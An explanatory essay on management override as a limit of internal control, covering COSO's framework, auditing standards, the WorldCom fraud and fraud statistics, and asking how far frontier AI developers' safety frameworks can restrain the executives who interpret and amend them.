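# Management override as a limit of internal control and of AI safety frameworks

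## What is management override, and how does it differ from legitimate intervention?

Management override is the use of an executive's authority to set aside controls that other people in the organisation must follow. A finance director who tells a bookkeeper to enter a sale that never happened overrides the company's accounting controls, however good those controls are. The concept comes from accounting and auditing, where it has a settled definition and auditors must look for it. It is also relevant to AI safety frameworks. Since 2023, a number of companies that build the most capable AI systems have published these policies on how they will test their models for severe dangers and what they will do if they find them. The companies' leaders also have a large say in how the policies apply. The accounting definition comes first here because its exact terms are needed to judge whether the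 concept fits these companies.

### COSO and internal control

The standard reference is COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013). COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a private body funded by five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. In the SEC Historical Society's *COSO at 30 Years* (2015), two of its former chairmen recalled that the associations came together in 1985 because false financial reporting by companies seemed to be on the rise. They sponsored a commission of inquiry under James Treadway, a former member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. One of the chairmen, Larry Rittenberg, said that people had until then thought of fraud as something that went on within a company. The commission's work drew attention to companies that enriched themselves by publishing false figures. Override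 is relevant to this kind of fraud because the people in charge of a company are the best placed to publish false figures.

In 1987, the Treadway Commission recommended a single benchmark for effective internal control. Several professional bodies had issued their own guidance, and companies had no agreed standard. Coopers & Lybrand wrote the new framework over three years, and COSO published it in 1992. Adoption was slower than its sponsors had hoped. According to Rittenberg, auditors who were used to checking transactions now had to consider governance and the conduct of company leaders. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, which requires managers to report on their controls over financial reporting and auditors to give an opinion on them. COSO's framework was the most comprehensive one available, and KPMG's handbook *Internal control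 over financial reporting* calls it the predominant framework in practice. The 2013 revision kept the original definition and five components and added seventeen principles. The US Government Accountability Office adapted the framework for federal agencies in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2014).

COSO defines internal control as a process that an organisation's board, managers and other staff carry out to give reasonable assurance that the organisation meets its objectives for effective operations, reliable reporting and compliance with the law. COSO stresses that the process consists of what people do at every level, and that manuals and forms are only part of it.

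The process has five components. The *control environment* is the set of standards, structures and examples of conduct that the board and senior managers establish, which affects the other four components. In *risk assessment*, managers work out what could keep the organisation from its objectives and compare that risk with what they are willing to tolerate. *Control activities* are the steps that limit risk, such as approvals, reconciliations of one record against another, and the division of tasks so that different people make and record a payment. *Information and communication* covers how staff, the board and outsiders get what they need to play their part, including a clear message from senior managers that control duties are serious. Through *monitoring*, the organisation checks that all the components exist and work, and reports any gaps to managers and the board. Senior managers take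 part in all five components, including by setting the tone, choosing the tolerances, selecting the controls and receiving the reports of problems.

COSO promises only "reasonable" assurance, partly because some objectives depend on events outside an organisation's control. In COSO's example, an airline wants 90% of its flights to leave on time. A hurricane can prevent that, so internal control can at most let managers know promptly how far they are from the target. Servicing equipment every 500 hours is largely within a company's power, so controls can give reasonable assurance that it gets done. Assurance is also limited because people inside the organisation misjudge, make mistakes and collude, and because managers can override controls. COSO warns that if management can override controls, "the entire system may fail". COSO offers this as a caution against treating internal control as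 a cure-all and does not claim that failure is common.

### Override and intervention

COSO defines management override as "overruling prescribed policies or procedures for illegitimate purposes", with the intent to gain personally or to make the organisation's performance or compliance look better than it is. The person responsible may be a member of senior management or the manager of a single division. Most of the motives COSO lists are ordinary business pressures, such as covering an unexpected loss of market share, meeting an unrealistic budget or reaching a sales target that determines a bonus. The company may also be about to sell shares, or want to hide a breach of a loan condition from the lender. The methods include lying to bankers, lawyers, accountants and suppliers, and issuing false purchase orders and invoices.

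Management intervention also departs from prescribed controls, but for legitimate purposes. COSO treats it as necessary because nobody can anticipate every risk and condition when designing a process. For example, a one-off transaction may turn out better if a manager handles it outside the standard procedure.

Override differs from legitimate intervention in purpose, authority, documentation and disclosure. A manager who intervenes uses a power that the company's procedures give her, within any limits they set, while a manager who overrides a control relies on her rank over the people who run it. COSO observes that managers who intervene generally act openly, under a policy or with notice to the appropriate staff, while those who override usually don't document or disclose what they did and intend to cover it up.

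The words "generally" and "usually" matter because, strictly, COSO's definitions rest on purpose, and the other features only normally accompany a good or bad one. But purpose is the hardest of the four features to establish, since nobody can inspect a motive. A board member or auditor has to infer it afterwards from evidence, such as whether any procedure gives the manager this power, whether there is a dated entry with a reason, and whom she told and when.

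At a hypothetical company that sells industrial pumps, no order above $50,000 may leave the warehouse until the credit department has checked that the customer can pay. On the last Friday of the quarter, the sales director releases a $300,000 order to a new customer without the check.

Suppose a flood has knocked out a town's water supply, the town needs the pumps at once, and the credit agency is closed until Monday. The company has an exceptions procedure that lets the sales director release an order before the credit check if the finance director agrees in writing. She states her reason on the form and gets his signature. The credit department receives a copy and makes the check on Monday. The form goes into a register that the internal auditors, the company's own staff who test its controls, read every quarter.

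Now suppose there is no flood. The director is $200,000 short of her bonus target and has heard that this customer is not paying its other suppliers. She does not ask the finance director, who would refuse. She tells the clerk who enters orders that the credit department has cleared the customer by telephone, and the clerk, who reports to her, ticks the box. The pumps go out and the sale counts towards the quarter.

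In both cases the goods leave unchecked, and the loss could be equally large, since a flooded town may also fail to pay. The cases differ in what the company knows afterwards. With the form in the register, the finance director knows about the unchecked $300,000 debt and can allow for it in the accounts. With the false tick, the records show a customer in good standing, the accounts probably overstate what the company will collect, and nobody except the director has a reason to look.

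The case is easy because all four features support the same classification in each version, but COSO's terms are harder to apply when the features conflict. If the director has the clerk tick the box to help the flooded town and gains nothing herself, her motive is good, but the tick still makes the company's compliance look better than it was, which is arguably enough for override. If she ships the pumps, leaves the box unticked and tells nobody, she gains nothing and creates no false document. Her purpose fits intervention, but everything an outsider could check looks like override. Such mixed cases will matter for AI developers, whose leaders may depart from a safety commitment for reasons they sincerely think good.

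### Design and operation

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditors of listed American companies, distinguishes two kinds of effectiveness in *AS 2201* (2007), its standard on auditing internal control. Design effectiveness is whether a control would achieve its purpose if people with the necessary authority and competence carried it out as written. Operating effectiveness is whether such people do carry it out as written. To test design, auditors interview staff, watch them work and read documents, often while following one transaction from start to finish. To test operation, they may also perform the control again themselves, which the PCAOB ranks as the strongest kind of evidence. Interviews alone are not sufficient evidence. COSO similarly distinguishes components that are "present" from components that are "functioning".

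Override is a failure in how a control operates, so a review of the control's design does not detect it. An auditor who read the pump company's credit rule and exceptions procedure would find them sound whether or not there was a flood. The order file would not help her either, because the box is ticked. She would have to ask the credit department for the report that the tick refers to. A design review can still establish whether the company has controls aimed at override, such as the auditors' quarterly reading of the register. The PCAOB counts these among entity-level controls, which work across the whole organisation and not on single transactions. But only evidence of what happened can show whether an executive bypassed the controls. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite some deviations, and leaves the auditor to work out what each one means, so she could draw very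 different conclusions from a signed exception and a false tick.

### What an AI safety framework is

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined them later. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counted only four companies that had done so by September 2024. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety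 Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from SaferAI, also counted twelve.

Most of these policies follow an if-then rule. For each danger it names, commonly help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it will need stronger safeguards. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quoted, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer tests its models to see whether they come near the threshold, typically before release and often during training and after release too. If a model reaches it, the developer must have the required safeguards in place. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and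 run elsewhere. Others limit what users can get the released model to do.

Someone then has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, whether the residual risk (the risk that remains once they are in place) is acceptable, and whether the release can go ahead. Many of the policies commit the company to hold back if the safeguards fall short. By METR's count, all twelve policies include measures to limit misuse of released models, some form of accountability and a provision for updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

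Developers began publishing these documents voluntarily, and many of the measures in them are still voluntary, as *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted in its November update. However, SB 53, a California law effective from 1 January 2026 according to The National Law Review, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

In accounting terms, a safety framework is a set of documented controls. The required safeguards serve as control activities, and the release decision is an approval, much like a credit department's clearance of an order. COSO's scheme is meant for any type of organisation and covers non-financial reporting, so its definition of override is not limited to financial matters. The distinction between a control's design and its operation also applies. Stelling and colleagues assessed what the twelve companies had written, which amounts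 to a review of design, and they acknowledge as a limitation that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice.

The pump company's sales director did not write the credit rule and could not change it at short notice, whereas the leaders of an AI developer usually have a say in what the safety framework contains, what its vaguer terms mean and when to revise it. Most of the twelve companies, according to Stelling and colleagues, use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even about major steps such as pausing development, and it is not clear who has the final decision or a veto. Such a leader seldom needs to falsely tick a box. She can grant a waiver, which is a decision not to follow a rule that applies, interpret the rule so that the act does not breach it, or amend the rule. She may do any of these openly and for reasons that she thinks sound. This discretion leaves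 open how far a safety framework still works as a control on the executives it should restrain, and how anyone outside the company could tell.

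## Why can better-designed controls not remove the risk?

Management override is one of six limitations on internal control that COSO lists, along with unsuitable objectives, poor judgement, mistakes, collusion and outside events. Better design helps with several of these. A second person who rechecks a calculation will catch many errors, and a written lending policy may limit the damage from one officer's poor judgement. Override is harder to design against because the person who defeats the control may have designed it.

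COSO's own advice has this difficulty, because it asks managers to choose controls that minimise the six limitations as far as is practical. That is sensible for mistakes, but for override it means asking managers to protect the organisation from themselves. COSO also has management carry out the fraud risk assessment, which should consider how vulnerable the organisation is to override. Its examples of board oversight include assessing the potential for override. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Management override of internal controls* (2005), a guide concerned with audit committees, describes override in its subtitle as "the Achilles' heel of fraud prevention".

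### The argument and its limits

The risk remains partly because managers design the controls. KPMG's *The COSO 2013 Framework* (2017) lists the principle that management establishes structures, reporting lines and authorities, with board oversight. A chief executive can therefore largely decide who needs whose approval, and for what. Managers also appoint the people who operate the controls, set their pay and can dismiss them, so a clerk who refuses an improper instruction puts her job at risk. Managers also prepare most of what the board and the auditors read, so the board and auditors may depend on an executive to tell them that he has overridden a control.

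Adding controls does not remove the risk of override so long as the people who run them answer to the executive the controls are meant to restrain. The pump company's sales director got her unchecked order out by having a clerk who reported to her tick a box. Suppose the order system instead releases goods only when the credit department enters a code. If that department reports to the finance director, the sales director can no longer get round the control, but the finance director can, by telling the department to enter the code. The company could give the codes to a compliance officer instead, but if she reports to the chief executive, he can give her the same instruction. Each change raises the rank that someone needs to get round the control, but the chief executive can still do it.

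Controls that operate below the most senior managers cannot be sufficient against those managers. They can still make override less likely, because every extra control means one more person whom an executive must instruct or deceive, and who may refuse, keep a copy or talk. In *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, the median loss from fraud was 50% lower in organisations that had surprise audits, and 53% lower in those that monitored their data for signs of fraud. These are correlations, and organisations that pay for such controls may differ in other ways, but they are some evidence that controls below the top help.

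The argument also weakens when the control is run by someone the executive cannot appoint, pay or dismiss. He cannot order an independent director or an outside auditor to look away. He can still mislead them, but a lie can fail where an order to a subordinate usually would not, particularly if they have a second source of information. The same argument could apply to the board, since directors may owe their seats to the chief executive. COSO places the selection of directors outside internal control and warns that a weak selection process may limit the board's ability to oversee the controls. Controls above management therefore depend on a selection process that the control system does not supply.

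### Collusion

Collusion, the other limitation on COSO's list that involves deliberate evasion, directly defeats the separation of duties. Companies have one person approve a payment and another record it so that a thief would need an accomplice. Suppose, for illustration, that one employee in a hundred would join in a theft. If two employees decide independently, both will be willing in only about one pair in 10,000. Collusion breaks the assumption of independence because one employee recruits the other.

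Override breaks the same assumption more easily. Colluders have to find and trust each other and usually share the proceeds, whereas a manager can give two subordinates the same instruction without telling either of them why. Moving staff between jobs or making them take holidays can break up a conspiracy between two clerks, but it does little if the manager who decides on the moves is giving the orders.

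Management override and collusion often occur together, since an executive who wants false records generally needs somebody to make them. ACFE found that 49% of its cases involved two or more people. The median loss was $55,000 for a person acting alone, $125,000 for two people and $324,000 for three or more. ACFE suggests that groups are better able to get around controls. This is plausible, but a large fraud may simply need more people.

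### WorldCom, 2001–2002

WorldCom, an American telephone company, shows how an instruction from senior executives passes through a set of controls. After the fraud became public, the board gave the investigation to three directors who had joined too late to be involved. Their *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) draws on staff interviews and company documents. They could not interview the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, or the controller, David Myers, who ran the accounts under Sullivan.

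The fraud concerned line costs, the charges for carrying calls and data, which made up about half of WorldCom's expenses. Accounting rules required the company to deduct them from revenue immediately. But when a company buys equipment, it records an asset and spreads the cost over the years of use. Recording a line cost as an asset therefore raises the current quarter's profit by roughly the whole amount.

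Investors watched line costs as a share of revenue, and WorldCom kept reporting about 42%. By early 2001 the true figure was around 50%. In 1999 and 2000 the finance staff had hidden the gap by drawing $3.3 billion out of accruals, which are sums set aside for future bills, and by the end of 2000 little was left. In July 2000 an accounting manager had suggested that WorldCom treat its unused network capacity as an asset. Myers and the director of general accounting, Buford Yates, rejected the idea because they could find no support for it in the accounting rules. WorldCom's own policy also prohibited it.

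On 17 April 2001 the operating managers reported that they could not cut line costs to the target. Three days later, on instructions from Myers's department, an employee booked the first entry of the kind that Myers and Yates had rejected.

| Quarter | Line costs recorded as assets | Dates of the entries | Effect on the published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2001 | $544 million | 20–24 April 2001 | Line costs at 42% of revenue instead of 50%, with the help of a further $227 million from an accrual |
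| Q2 2001 | $560 million | 17 July 2001 | Pre-tax profit of $159 million instead of a loss of $401 million |
| Q3 2001 | $743 million | 19 October 2001 | Line costs at 42% of revenue instead of 50% |
| Q4 2001 | $841 million | 23–25 January 2002 | Pre-tax profit of $401 million instead of a loss of $440 million |
| Q1 2002 | $818 million | 12 and 17 April 2002 | Pre-tax profit of $240 million instead of a loss of $578 million |

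The five amounts total about $3.5 billion. Beresford and colleagues concluded that Sullivan appeared to have made the decision, with the involvement or at least the cooperation of Myers and Yates. They had no direct evidence that Ebbers knew, although Sullivan said afterwards that he did. The Department of Justice later indicted Ebbers, alleging that he and Sullivan met regularly to review the company's internal revenue and expense reports.

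WorldCom had several controls on paper besides the policy itself. Capital spending required an Authorization for Expenditure, a form used to approve and track each project. Property Accounting kept the inventory of assets, Capital Reporting tracked spending in a separate system, and the two groups regularly compared their totals. The company also had an internal audit department, an audit committee and an outside auditor, Arthur Andersen. A written policy listed whom employees should contact if anyone asked them to do something unlawful.

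The entries avoided the authorisation form because staff made them directly in the general ledger, the company's central accounting record. The totals kept by Capital Reporting and Property Accounting should then have differed from the ledger. But Myers asked Capital Reporting to raise its figures, and in the third quarter he gave its head the amount on a Post-it note. Staff in Property Accounting understood that their instructions also came from him. Both groups changed their records, so the totals matched.

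The same executives also limited what the overseers could see. In July 2001 Myers told the employee in charge of system security to keep internal auditors out of the part of the ledger that held head-office adjustments, and the employee complied. In August Andersen sent its plan for testing assets under construction, the category that held the false assets. Within a week the head of Property Accounting had moved the first quarter's $544 million into another account as ten assets of $54.4 million each. In September the budget staff received an order to cut the 2001 line-cost budget retroactively by $2.7 billion, which removed a gap between budgeted and reported costs that directors might have asked about.

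Some of the staff refused. By January 2002 nobody in Property Accounting was comfortable making the entry, so an accountant in General Accounting made it. A manager in Capital Reporting would not spread the amount across the business lines, so his superior did it. In April a director in General Accounting declined to ask his staff for the next entry, and the head of Property Accounting also refused when Yates telephoned him. Two weeks later the accountant who had made the January entry made this one too. Yates wrote to Myers that month, "Where do I sign my confession?" The refusals delayed the entries slightly but did not prevent any of them, because Myers and Yates could always ask somebody else. Staff told the investigators that they feared for their jobs, and one manager who went along with the entries was worried about his immigration status.

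Internal audit eventually found the entries, although it reported in most respects to Sullivan and until 2002 generally did not review financial reporting. It came across references to the adjustments late in 2001 during an audit of capital spending. In the spring of 2002, after Ebbers had resigned, the auditors under Cynthia Cooper returned to the subject and kept going when Sullivan and Myers tried to discourage them. They found the evidence in the general ledger, which WorldCom had repeatedly refused to open to Andersen. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries. The audit committee took the matter up at once and gave Sullivan a chance to justify the accounting in writing. The board then dismissed him, and on 25 June 2002 the company announced that it had wrongly moved $3.852 billion of line costs. It filed for bankruptcy less than a month later.

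WorldCom is an imperfect test of the argument because its controls were also badly designed. General accounting staff routinely booked entries of hundreds of millions of dollars on an e-mailed or spoken request. The company's new auditor, KPMG (2003), reported material weaknesses, deficiencies serious enough that a large misstatement might well go unnoticed. A system that rejected undocumented entries would have made the fraud slower and riskier, but it probably would not have stopped Sullivan, because his department controlled who could see the ledger and could have produced documents as well as entries. He was stopped by a group of auditors who found another way to the records and a committee of directors he could not dismiss.

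### How often does it happen?

A single case cannot show whether override is common. COSO has sponsored two studies of financial reporting fraud, covering cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought in 1987–1997 and 1998–2007. In both periods, the SEC named the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both in most cases. This fits the argument, since false accounts at a listed company are hard to publish without the involvement of someone senior. But the studies include only cases that the SEC discovered and chose to pursue. The SEC may well prefer to name senior people, and being named is only an allegation.

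ACFE's survey covers a wider range of fraud. Between July and September 2025, the association asked its certified examiners to describe the largest case of occupational fraud each had investigated since January 2024, provided the investigation was complete and they were reasonably sure who was responsible. Of 10,276 responses, ACFE could use 2,402, from 143 countries and territories. According to the examiners, the main control weakness was most often a lack of controls (33% of cases), followed by override of existing controls (19%) and a lack of management review (18%). ACFE's *2024 Report to the Nations* (2024) also attributed 19% of cases to override.

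This figure does not measure how often management override in COSO's sense occurs. Examiners chose override in about a fifth of cases at every rank, including those where the culprit was an ordinary employee, so the category must include people who got round a control without having any authority over it. ACFE also defines occupational fraud as enriching oneself by misusing the employer's resources, and 90% of the cases involved theft or misuse of assets. Only 6% involved false financial statements, the kind of fraud WorldCom's executives committed. Those cases had the highest median loss, at $1 million, although ACFE counts the size of the misstatement as the loss for them.

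Rank makes a larger difference to the damage and to what happens afterwards:

| Position of the main culprit | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time to detection | Dismissed | No punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | 75% | 2% |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | 68% | 2% |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | 52% | 12% |

Override is one likely reason for the larger losses. Andi McNeal, an ACFE vice president, made this point in ASIS International's *Analyzing the Occupational Fraud Problem* (2024), adding that people at the top also know the business and its weak spots. Senior people also have access to more money, so the difference in loss does not measure the effect of override alone. The difference in punishment suggests that rank still protects some people after the fraud is discovered, though owners may be a special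 case because often nobody can dismiss them.

The routine checks that the culprits had to get past uncovered only a minority of these frauds. Tips led to 43% of the discoveries, internal audit to 15% and management review to 13%, and no other method accounted for more than about 5%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and roughly a third came from outsiders such as customers and suppliers. This fits the argument, because a tip can reach an overseer without passing through the manager concerned. But people who suspect fraud may not report it. At WorldCom many people knew or suspected, yet apparently nobody raised the accounting with internal audit before April 2002, and some employees believed that the department reported only to Sullivan.

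All these figures describe frauds that somebody detected. An executive who overrides a control successfully, and whose company recovers before anyone looks, appears in neither the SEC's cases nor ACFE's. The times to detection suggest that the figures understate executives' share of fraud, because a fraud that runs for 23 months is in progress on more days than one that runs for 8. Multiplying each rank's share of cases by its median duration gives owners and executives about 29% of the frauds in progress on any given day, against 16% of the solved ones. This estimate is rough because it uses medians in place of averages and assumes that the surveyed cases are typical. It also leaves out the frauds that nobody ever finds, and a survey of investigators cannot measure how many of those there are or identify who commits them.

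## What do auditing standards require auditors to do about it?

An executive who successfully overrides a control leaves few signs, so auditors cannot wait for signs before looking. *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) sets the rules on fraud for the many countries that follow the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), and the PCAOB's *AS 2401* does the same for listed American companies. Both require specific tests for override in every audit. The international revision applies to financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so most companies will first come under it in their 2027 accounts.

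Both standards require the auditor to seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error or falsehood large enough to matter to the people who rely on the accounts. The IAASB concedes that an audit is more likely to miss fraud by managers than by employees.

### Why auditors must presume the risk

Auditors normally do more work where they judge the risk to be higher. If they test a company's controls and find that they work, they can usually check fewer transactions directly. This reasoning fails for override because, in the IAASB's words, managers can override controls "that otherwise appear to be operating effectively". The pump company's falsely ticked order would pass such a test as easily as a truthfully ticked one.

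The IAASB holds that the risk of override exists in every organisation, though its level varies. It therefore requires auditors to treat override as a fraud risk to the accounts as a whole, whatever they think of the risk at a particular client. Auditors must carry out three procedures aimed at override, then decide whether the client needs more. If managers' bonuses depend on profit, for example, an auditor might also test whether the company has recorded all its expenses.

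Auditors must also presume a risk of fraud in how a company records revenue, but they can rebut that presumption, for instance when the revenue is too simple to be worth falsifying. One of the IAASB's examples is a landlord with a single tenant and predictable rent that uses an independent firm for its accounting. Auditors cannot rebut the risk of override, because every company has managers who can reach its records.

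The PCAOB tells auditors to allow for fraud "regardless of the auditor's belief about management's honesty and integrity", even when they have a long and friendly relationship with the client. It also tells them not to assume that managers are dishonest. An auditor's trust usually rests on earlier audits that went smoothly, but audits also go smoothly when a fraud is well hidden. Because the rule covers every client, auditors can also test the chief executive's journal entries without accusing him of anything.

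The IAASB has removed a similar reminder that was in the previous international standard. According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), a staff paper on the revision, the board thought that referring to past beliefs might distract auditors from the current audit. Some respondents to the draft wanted to keep the reminder because it explicitly told auditors to put their trust aside. Both sides want the auditor to disregard the client's reputation, but they disagree about how to word the standard.

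Managers can anticipate compulsory tests. A finance director who has sat through ten audits knows roughly what the auditors will ask for and when. The IAASB therefore requires auditors to make part of their work unpredictable, for instance by visiting a site unannounced or testing amounts they would normally consider too small to test.

### Testing journal entries

A journal entry records a change in the accounts, such as moving an amount from expenses to assets. Computer systems generate many entries automatically, but finance staff can also make them by hand. They can also adjust the published figures without changing the general ledger, which auditors call a top-side adjustment. A manual entry is a convenient way to override controls because it can change the company's profit without a fake customer or invoice.

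The IAASB requires the auditor to ask the people who prepare the accounts whether they know of any inappropriate or unusual entries. She must also obtain evidence that the company's list of entries is complete, since she cannot select an entry that is missing from it. One way to check is to add every listed entry to the opening balances and compare the result with the closing balances. She then selects entries made at the end of the period, considers whether to test others from earlier in the year, and examines the documents supporting the entries she tests.

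The PCAOB lists features that false entries often have. They may involve seldom-used accounts, come from people who do not normally make entries, appear at or after the end of the period with little explanation, or contain round numbers. Checking for these features might have flagged WorldCom's late, unsupported entries if the company had given its auditor access to the ledger.

The test works best against an executive who changes the figures directly and cannot produce documents to justify the change. It is weaker if he can produce them. The PCAOB acknowledges that auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained as experts in doing so, and that several employees may agree on a false explanation.

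The test also misses false information that enters the accounts in the ordinary way. The pump company's unchecked order would appear as a normal sale in the usual account, because the lie was in the credit check, not the ledger. Automation does not solve this because, as the IAASB warns, a manager may change the amounts a system posts automatically and leave little or no visible evidence.

### Reviewing estimates for bias

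Many figures in a company's accounts are predictions, such as how many customers will fail to pay or how much warranty repairs will cost. Managers make these predictions, and usually no document can prove one wrong at the time. The IAASB says that fraudulent reporting often involves deliberately misstated estimates. The auditor looks for signs of bias in the current estimates, such as a change of method that no new circumstances explain. She also compares the previous year's estimates with what happened.

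These figures are invented. At the end of 2025, the pump company estimated five future costs, and its auditor worked out a range she considered reasonable for each. The company reported a profit of $5 million before tax, and she treated misstatements above $250,000 as material. A year later, the actual costs are known.

| Future cost | Auditor's reasonable range | Company's estimate | Actual cost | Underestimate |
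|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who will not pay | $400,000–700,000 | $420,000 | $600,000 | $180,000 |
| Warranty repairs | $800,000–1,200,000 | $850,000 | $1,050,000 | $200,000 |
| Stock that will not sell | $300,000–600,000 | $320,000 | $480,000 | $160,000 |
| Settlement of a lawsuit | $500,000–1,000,000 | $550,000 | $740,000 | $190,000 |
| Refunds for returned pumps | $200,000–350,000 | $210,000 | $290,000 | $80,000 |
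| Total | $2,200,000–3,850,000 | $2,350,000 | $3,160,000 | $810,000 |

Each estimate was within the reasonable range, and none was wrong by a material amount, so an auditor who considered them one at a time would have had no grounds to object. But all five were near the bottom of their ranges and proved too low, and together they raised the 2025 profit by $810,000, or 16%. If the executives needed a profit of $4.5 million to earn their bonuses, they earned them only because of the low estimates. The profit would have been $4.19 million with the actual costs, and $4.325 million with estimates at the midpoint of each range, which required no hindsight.

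This pattern does not prove intent. If honest estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, and their errors are independent, all five will be too low about one time in 32. The errors may also share a cause, such as a recession, when more customers fail to pay and more stock goes unsold. The auditor uses the result to judge the current year's estimates. If she finds indicators of bias there too, the IAASB requires her to re-evaluate the estimates taken as a whole, and the PCAOB requires her to consider whether the bias creates a risk of fraud.

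A look-back can reveal a habit of biased estimates but not a single instance, and it does so a year late. There is nothing to compare in a company's first year, or when a cost takes many years to become known. The auditor also has to work out whether high or low estimates would have suited the managers. In a very good year, they may overestimate costs so that they can release the excess and raise profit in a bad year. Of the three procedures, this one deals most directly with judgements that executives are entitled to make, so it is the most relevant to the decisions that AI developers' leaders make about residual risk.

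### Examining unusual transactions

An executive can also improve the accounts with a real transaction that has no business purpose. Suppose that on 29 December the pump company sells a warehouse for $2 million to a firm that the chief executive's brother owns. The company records a $600,000 profit and buys the warehouse back in January. The contract is genuine and the journal entry matches it, so a test of the entry would find adequate support. The transaction is suspicious because the company had no reason to sell a building it still needed.

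For a significant transaction that is outside the normal course of business or otherwise unusual, the PCAOB requires the auditor to read the documents and compare them with the managers' explanations. She must check whether the company approved the transaction under its own procedures and whether the other party can afford it. She must also consider warning signs, such as needless complexity, related parties, a reversal soon after the period ends, or a result that lets the company reach a financial target. She must then evaluate whether the company has properly accounted for and disclosed the transaction. The warehouse sale would show several of these warning signs.

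In these steps, auditors infer a transaction's purpose from its approval, documentation and disclosure. An outsider would use the same evidence to tell override from legitimate intervention. The IAASB's requirement is shorter. Auditors must evaluate the transaction's business rationale, and the guidance lists warning signs, such as managers not having discussed the transaction with the board.

The procedure can miss a scheme made up of many small, ordinary-looking sales, because the auditor examines only transactions she considers significant and unusual. She also has to know that a transaction exists, and she often learns this from board minutes or from the managers themselves. Even when she examines a genuine contract, a secret side agreement may have changed its terms. If the sales director privately promises a customer that it can return all its pumps in January, the December contract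 and invoice will still look like a completed sale. The PCAOB accepts that an auditor may not discover such an agreement.

### What the 2025 revision changed

The IAASB began the revision after corporate failures in several countries led people to ask what auditors were doing about fraud. It received 89 responses to its 2024 draft, and all 16 board members voted for the final text. The revised standard keeps the three procedures, and most of the changes concern the work around them.

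Auditors must now apply what the IAASB calls a "fraud lens" to the general standards on assessing and responding to risk. For example, an auditor studying how a company is run must also ask how its managers could exploit those arrangements. Respondents generally supported this but complained that the draft repeated existing rules, which might lead auditors to do the same work twice. The board removed some of the repetition and added a requirement that auditors reconsider their fraud assessments against all the evidence they have gathered.

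If the company has a whistleblower programme, the auditor must find out how it works and how managers and the board deal with allegations. The draft included this only as guidance. Some respondents wanted a firm requirement because such programmes often uncover fraud, while others feared that auditors would treat the lack of a programme as a deficiency in every company. The final rule applies only where a programme exists. It directs auditors to the source that uncovered the most frauds in ACFE's survey, but it doesn't help at companies where employees have nowhere to report.

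Unless the law forbids it or all the directors are managers themselves, an auditor who suspects fraud by managers must tell the directors and discuss with them what further testing the audit needs. For fraud by other people, the final text requires a report to the board unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, whereas the draft required one only if the accounts were materially wrong.

Key audit matters are the issues that mattered most in that year's audit. In the published report, auditors must now put any that relate to fraud under a heading that makes this clear. The draft standard would also have required auditors to state when there were none, but respondents argued that readers might take this as a guarantee that there was no fraud. They also expected auditors to use uninformative standard wording, as some already had in a country with a similar rule. The IAASB dropped the required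 statement and deleted a sentence that might have suggested that override should always be a key audit matter. Override is a risk in every company, so reporting it is of little use to investors unless the auditor explains what was particular to the company being audited.

The sharpest disagreement was about forged documents. The old standard included a sentence allowing auditors to accept records as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The IAASB removed it, although accounting firms objected that this might appear to extend their duties. Regulators wanted the board to remove the same idea from another standard too. The change may make little practical difference, because auditors still do not have to design procedures specifically to find forgeries. The board also refused to require a "suspicious mindset" because it thought this would blur the line between an audit and a forensic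 investigation.

### Why one material weakness is enough

Auditors of listed American companies may also have to give an opinion on the company's internal controls. Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, the auditor must evaluate whether the company has controls that address override. These may cover late or unusual journal entries, significant estimates, transactions with related parties, and pressures on managers to falsify results. At a smaller company, where executives operate many controls personally, closer oversight by the audit committee may address the risk of override.

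How serious a deficiency is depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would let a misstatement through and on how large that misstatement could be. A deficiency can be serious even if no misstatement has occurred. If a finance director can make and approve his own entries, the company may have a material weakness even if every entry so far has been honest.

The PCAOB treats fraud by senior management, "whether or not material", as an indicator of a material weakness. Suppose the finance director claims $4,000 for a family holiday as business travel. The amount is trivial for a company with a profit of $5 million, but he also supervises the staff who prepare the accounts, chooses the estimates and gives the auditor written assurances. The false claim shows that he is willing to deceive the company and that its controls did not stop him. A warehouse clerk who stole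 $4,000 of stock would raise less concern, because he has no access to the rest of the accounts. The auditor still has to decide whether there is a material weakness, but she cannot dismiss the finance director's fraud just because the amount was small.

If a company has one material weakness, its internal control over financial reporting cannot be effective, and the auditor must give an adverse opinion on that control. A company with 199 sound controls and one material weakness would still get an adverse opinion, because the opinion depends on whether the system gives reasonable assurance against a material misstatement, rather than on the proportion of controls that work. Careful checks on petty cash and payroll do not make it harder for a finance director to add $3 million to profit unseen.

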